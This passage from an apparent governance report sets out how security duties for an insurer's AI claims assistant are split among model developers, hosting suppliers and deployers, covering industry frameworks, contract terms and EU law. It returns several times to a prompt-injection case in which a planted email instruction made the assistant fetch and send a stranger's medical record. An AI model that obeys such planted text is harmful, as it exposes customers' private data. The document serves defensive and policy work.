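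Clear ownership may well reduce risk, but these answers can't establish that. The same person judged both the programme and the risk, and a CISO who controls the budget has more reason to feel optimistic, whatever attackers are doing. Security Today reports opinions rather than incident counts, and none of these surveys compares the number of incidents under a CISO, a chief AI officer, a committee and business units. Such a comparison would be hard to make, because an organisation with a clear owner and good logs may discover more leaks than one that isn't looking for them.

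As a narrower test, the insurer could set off a false alert without warning at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and time how long it takes someone to stop the assistant's email.

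## Dividing responsibility between model developers, suppliers and users

The insurer's staff can stop the assistant's email at any hour but cannot change the supplier's model, so the two companies have to divide the work of securing the assistant. Most published schemes for doing this adapt an older one from cloud computing.

### Shared responsibility in cloud computing

A company that runs its own data centre is responsible for everything in it, from door locks to user accounts. When the company rents computing from a cloud provider, some of these duties pass to the provider. Microsoft, a large cloud provider, explains that the division depends on the type of service. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents computers and installs its own software. With platform as a service (PaaS), the provider also runs the tools on which the customer builds an application. With software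 as a service (SaaS), the customer uses a finished application. The provider does the most under SaaS, but the customer still decides who gets an account and what data goes in.

In conventional cloud computing, either the provider or the customer is usually responsible for a failure. The provider is responsible if a thief steals a disk from the data centre, and the customer is responsible if an employee gives away a password. Responsibility for the leak through the claims assistant is harder to assign. The supplier's model followed the planted instruction, the insurer's software fetched the record, and the insurer had allowed the assistant to open it. The supplier can also change the assistant's behaviour by updating the model, without changing anything the insurer runs.

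Microsoft adds that users of generative AI have more influence over its output than users of other software, and recommends educating them. Education helps with employees, but anyone with an email account, including criminals, can write to the claims assistant.

### Buying a service, building on a hosted model or running your own

The insurer could have got its assistant in three ways. It could have subscribed to a finished claims assistant that a software company built and runs. It could have built the assistant itself and sent each request to a model on the supplier's computers, which is what it did. Or it could have downloaded an open-weight model and run it on its own or rented machines.

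| Task | Finished service | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the model | The developer, which may not be the seller | The developer | The insurer, by fine-tuning or replacing it |
| Filter inputs | The seller, perhaps with settings the insurer can adjust | The supplier at the model, the insurer in its own software | The insurer |
| Limit tools | The seller builds the limits and the insurer chooses the settings | The insurer | The insurer |
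| Protect data | The insurer decides what to connect, and the seller secures what it holds | The insurer secures its database, and the supplier secures the requests it receives | The insurer |
| See the logs | The seller, which decides what to pass on | The insurer sees emails and tool calls, and the supplier sees how its systems handled each request | The insurer |

The seller of a finished service can repair a flaw for every customer at once, as Microsoft did after EchoLeak. Microsoft recommends that organisations start with finished services because these require the least responsibility and expertise from the customer. Microsoft benefits from this advice because it sells such services, but the advice is still reasonable for a firm with one security specialist. The firm should first check whether it can limit which data the service can access. If the only option is to connect the whole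 customer database, the firm can accept that or buy something else.

With an open-weight model, the insurer has the most control but gets the least outside help. No supplier can change the model unexpectedly. However, the model's resistance to attack stays as it was when downloaded unless the insurer retrains or replaces it, and no supplier is watching for attacks that have already hit other customers.

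### Where the published schemes differ

Microsoft divides an AI system into three layers. The platform layer runs the model, the application layer connects it to data and tools, and the usage layer covers accounts, policies and training. Whoever performs the tasks in a layer is generally responsible for their security. According to a Microsoft e-book (Microsoft), the customer is responsible for its models, data and applications under IaaS, and for how people use the service and what data they provide under SaaS. Under PaaS, Microsoft "shares responsibility" with the customer for designing, tuning and integrating the model. The insurer uses PaaS, and this wording leaves it unclear who retests the assistant after a change.

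The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association, divides responsibility control by control in a spreadsheet called the AI Controls Matrix. According to Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix*, it has 243 controls in 18 domains, with columns for who owns each one. Virtualization Review (2026) reports that version 1.1 has 13 controls on model security, including the protection of weights. The matrix lists five roles: model providers, cloud providers, application providers, AI customers and "orchestrated service providers", the CSA's term for companies whose platforms connect models to an organisation's other systems. The CSA also publishes a questionnaire that the insurer can ask its supplier to complete, although the supplier is then assessing itself. Some controls in the matrix have shared owners, so the insurer still has to agree with its supplier on how to divide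 responsibility for those.

The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), says that each component should have exactly one accountable party, but it breaks this rule in several places. A table on prompts marks retrieved documents, which can contain planted instructions, as "shared" under PaaS. For the most autonomous agents, the company that supplies the agent platform shares accountability with the application's developer. The summary table marks every layer under IaaS as both fully owned by the customer and managed by the provider.

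The table on prompts also makes the model's developer accountable for the built-in safety instructions even when the customer runs the model on rented computers. The developer can publish a better version of an open-weight model but can't install it on the insurer's machines, so the updates will not happen unless the insurer takes them on.

All of these documents come from companies that sell AI or from industry bodies. They propose how to divide the work, but they don't bind a supplier that hasn't agreed to them. CoSAI notes that Amazon Web Services had published no such scheme for AI by May 2026.

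### Who answers for the injected email

CoSAI works through a case very close to the insurer's, in which a prompt injection gets past a customer chatbot's safeguards and exposes personal data. It divides accountability among four parties:

- The model's developer answers for how easily the model follows planted instructions, and for documenting known weaknesses.
- The platform provider answers for keeping its customers' systems separate, so that an attack on one doesn't spread to others.
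- The application's developer answers for checking inputs and for the controls on what data the chatbot can reach.
- The deploying organisation answers for classifying the data, deciding which of it the chatbot may use, and having an incident plan.

The insurer built its own assistant, so it fills both of the last two roles. That seems right for this attack, because the insurer was responsible for setting the missing limit on the lookup tool. The supplier could not have known the limit was missing, because its systems received an email, a request for a record and then the record itself, just as they do when the assistant answers an honest customer.

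The insurer, by contrast, knows every permission the assistant has and can measure how often the attacker's email works. But it can't see why the model sometimes follows the email's instructions, and it can't train the model to do so less often.

The customer whose medical report leaked will complain to the insurer, whichever layer failed. CoSAI mentions a Canadian ruling that made an airline pay $812.02 after its chatbot misstated the bereavement policy. That case is only a rough guide because it concerned a wrong answer rather than an attack. Still, the insurer should not expect to satisfy a customer by blaming its supplier.

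### Contract terms that would close the gap

CoSAI leaves liability and remedies to contracts and the law. NIST, in its report on the May workshop, still lists the clarification of duties between developers and deployers as future work. For now the insurer has to put what it needs in the contract. The figures below are illustrations:

| Term | What can go wrong without it | What the contract could require |
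|---|---|---|
| Notice of model changes | A new version arrives on Friday night, and nobody has tested the assistant with it | 30 days' notice, with the old version available for 60 days, and same-day notice of urgent security fixes |
| Incident notice | The insurer deletes its logs before it hears of the supplier's breach | A first notice within 24 hours, even if incomplete, and a contact who answers at weekends |
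| Log access | The insurer can't find out which model version or filter handled an email | The supplier keeps these details for a year and hands them over within a day during an incident |
| Testing rights | The supplier mistakes the insurer's red team for criminals and closes its account | Permission for agreed attacks on the insurer's own assistant, and the supplier's test results for each new version |
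| Liability | The supplier's payment covers a small part of the loss | A higher limit on compensation when the supplier breaks one of the terms above |

The notice period has to be longer than the insurer's tests, or the old version will be unavailable before the AI team has finished testing. Urgent fixes need the exception because 30 days is a long time to leave a known weakness unfixed.

Asking the supplier to keep everything for a year would leave a second copy of customers' medical reports with the supplier. The insurer can log the text it sends and receives, so it needs the supplier to keep only the details that the insurer can't record itself, such as the exact model version and the decisions of the supplier's filters. The insurer should also ask which other companies receive its data, since the breach at Fireworks AI exposed data belonging to Fireworks AI's customers.

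Liability will probably be the hardest term to agree on. Suppose the insurer pays $120,000 a year for the model, and the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees. If a leak costs $600,000, the insurer bears at least $480,000. The insurer can more realistically ask for a higher liability limit for failures in duties the supplier controls, such as giving notice on time, than ask the supplier to pay for every successful prompt injection. No supplier can prevent them all, and one that agreed to pay would have to charge for the risk.

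A small insurer may be unable to change a large supplier's standard terms. It can still choose a supplier that lets customers stay on a fixed model version, and it can restrict the lookup tool without anyone's agreement. An insurer that downloads an open-weight model usually has no one to negotiate with, because the licence typically excludes liability.

### What European rules assign to whom

European rules impose some of these duties whatever the contract provides, though several have not started to apply:

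| Rule | Who has the duty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, duties for high-risk systems, including Article 15 | Providers and deployers | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Developers of those models | In force since 2 August 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Manufacturers | In force since 11 September 2026 |
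| Cyber Resilience Act, most other duties | Manufacturers | Start on 11 December 2027 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Five named roles | Published in December 2025, voluntary |

In the AI Act, the "provider" of a system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under their own name. An insurer that builds an assistant on a hosted model is therefore probably both the assistant's provider and its deployer. The model's supplier is the provider of a general-purpose model, a separate role with its own duties.

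Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, they must be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The article lists poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. It doesn't mention prompt injection, although the general wording should cover it, and it sets no maximum success rate for attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) draws on machine-learning research to examine how hard such legal terms are to apply, and is meant to help the people who write the technical standards.

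Those standards are late, which is one reason for the postponement. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started. The law firm Cooley notes that the duties for general-purpose models still stayed in force and that the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August as planned.

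Even after December 2027, Article 15 probably won't apply to the claims assistant. The Act's high-risk category for insurance covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, not questions about burst pipes. A model that set health premiums would fall into that category, and its deployer would have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the model, monitor it, and keep the automatic logs under the deployer's control for at least six months.

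Under the amending law, the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model must also agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs. Publishers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. It is unclear how a company that simply downloads such a model will get a written agreement.

A related rule applies when a company turns another supplier's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one. The original supplier must then disclose the system's known limitations and failure modes and give the company access for testing. But the supplier can avoid this duty by clearly specifying in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Cautious suppliers will probably include this prohibition in their standard terms, which would leave the companies that most need the information with no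 right to it.

### Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers connected hardware and software products. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe incident that affects a product's security. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page lists three deadlines: an early warning within 24 hours of the manufacturer becoming aware, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available, or within a month for a severe incident. Manufacturers file all three through a single website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and described in its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*.

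Manufacturers must also tell affected users how to protect themselves, according to *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026). The reporting duty doesn't require anyone to repair the flaw, and the duties on handling vulnerabilities start only in December 2027. The reporting duty also covers products already on sale, according to Jones Day (2026).

These rules mostly do not apply to hosted models. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that the Act applies only to software that reaches users, for example as a download, so software they only access remotely usually falls outside it. DLA Piper (2026) describes an exception for remote processing that is essential to a product's core functions.

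As long as customers only send emails, they install nothing, so the insurer is probably not a manufacturer. If the insurer then puts the assistant into a phone app, the app is a product even if it is free, and the software behind it may count as part of the product. A planted instruction that exposed another customer's record could then be a severe incident, because Werry and colleagues include in that term any event that harms a product's ability to protect important data. This would be true even if nobody had agreed to call prompt injection a vulnerability.

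The insurer might have very little time to report an incident. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, warns that a customer's complaint can start the reporting period. If a woman wrote on Saturday morning that she had received a stranger's medical report, the early warning could be due on Sunday. The insurer would need facts from its supplier by Tuesday for the full notification, but the supplier might not have to report the incident itself if it only hosts the model. The incident clause in the contract would therefore have to require the supplier to provide those facts in time.

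Other laws cover some of what the CRA leaves out. DLA Piper mentions NIS2, which includes digital service providers, and DORA, which is for the financial sector. DORA has applied to most EU insurers since January 2025 and requires their contracts with technology suppliers to provide for help during incidents. Suppliers should therefore expect EU insurers to ask for such a clause.

### The roles in ETSI EN 304 223

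*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (EN 304 223, 2025), from the European standards body ETSI, goes further than either law in assigning security tasks to named roles. It builds on a British government code of practice, which the government plans to update to match the ETSI document, according to Wired-Gov.

The five roles are developers, system operators, data custodians, end-users and affected entities. The insurer is a system operator because it put the assistant into use, a developer because the definition includes anyone who creates or adapts an AI system, and a data custodian because it controls access to the customer records. ETSI defines affected entities as those "not directly affected" by AI systems. This looks like a drafting error, because read literally it excludes a policyholder who has never used the assistant but whose record goes to a stranger.

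In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation:

| Task | Role | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Tell operators about threats the developer cannot resolve | Developer | Required |
| Give the system only the permissions it needs | Developer and system operator | Required |
| Test the system before deployment | System operator, with the developer's support | Required |
| Log system and user actions | System operator | Required |
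| Share test findings with operators | Developer | Recommended |
| Help operators evaluate model changes, for example through early access | Developer | Recommended |
| Support users during an incident, under a process agreed in contracts | Developer and system operator | Recommended |

The standard only recommends much of what the insurer wants from its supplier. Developers must notify operators of security updates, but the standard doesn't require them to give operators advance notice of other changes to a model or to hand over their logs. System operators must tell end-users before updating a model. The insurer could therefore have to warn its customers about a change that its supplier had no duty to announce to it in advance. A buyer can correct this by citing the standard in the contract and changing the relevant "should" to "shall".

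### Whether developers or deployers should bear more

Those who want developers to take more responsibility can point out that only the developer can change a hosted model. An improvement to the model reaches every customer, whereas without it thousands of deployers would each have to build and test their own safeguard. The developer also sees attacks on all its customers and knows the model's test results, while many small deployers have nobody who understands prompt injection. If developers never had to pay for leaks, they would have less reason to spend money on making their models resistant to attacks.

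The harm a model can do depends on what a deployer connects it to. The same model can correct spelling at one company and open medical records at another, and the developer may not know how each company uses it. Deployers also decide whether to use an agent and whether a person reads its replies before they go out.

The deployer's control is much stronger than the developer's against the leak at the insurer. If 1% of planted instructions succeed, independently of each other, an attacker who sends 200 has an 87% chance of at least one success. Halving the success rate would be a considerable achievement for the developer, but it would reduce that chance only to 63%. A lookup tool limited to the sender's own records would not return a stranger's record in any of the 200 cases, provided that the check on the sender works.

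The argument for holding deployers responsible is weaker for other harms. An insurer can't find a backdoor planted during pre-training by reading its own access rules, and limiting the assistant's tools doesn't stop it from falsely promising flood cover. The argument is also weaker when the deployer buys a finished service, because the seller decides what the assistant can do and how finely the deployer can restrict it. Much of the deployer's duty should then move to the seller.

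Making either the developer or the deployer liable for all losses would work badly. A developer that had to pay for every leak might forbid customers to connect its model to sensitive records, or charge careful customers for the mistakes of careless ones. If the deployer were liable instead, it would pay for harm caused by updates it never had a chance to test. It seems fairer for each company to be responsible for the controls it alone can operate, and for the developer to disclose the weaknesses it can't remove.

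ETSI's requirement on unresolved threats comes close to this. It recommends that the disclosure describe the risks, their possible effects and what operators can do about them. A developer could still try to satisfy it with one sentence in a manual warning that the model may follow instructions in outside text. The insurer could learn much more from the attack success rate for each new version, the number of attempts behind it, and the tools the model had during the test.
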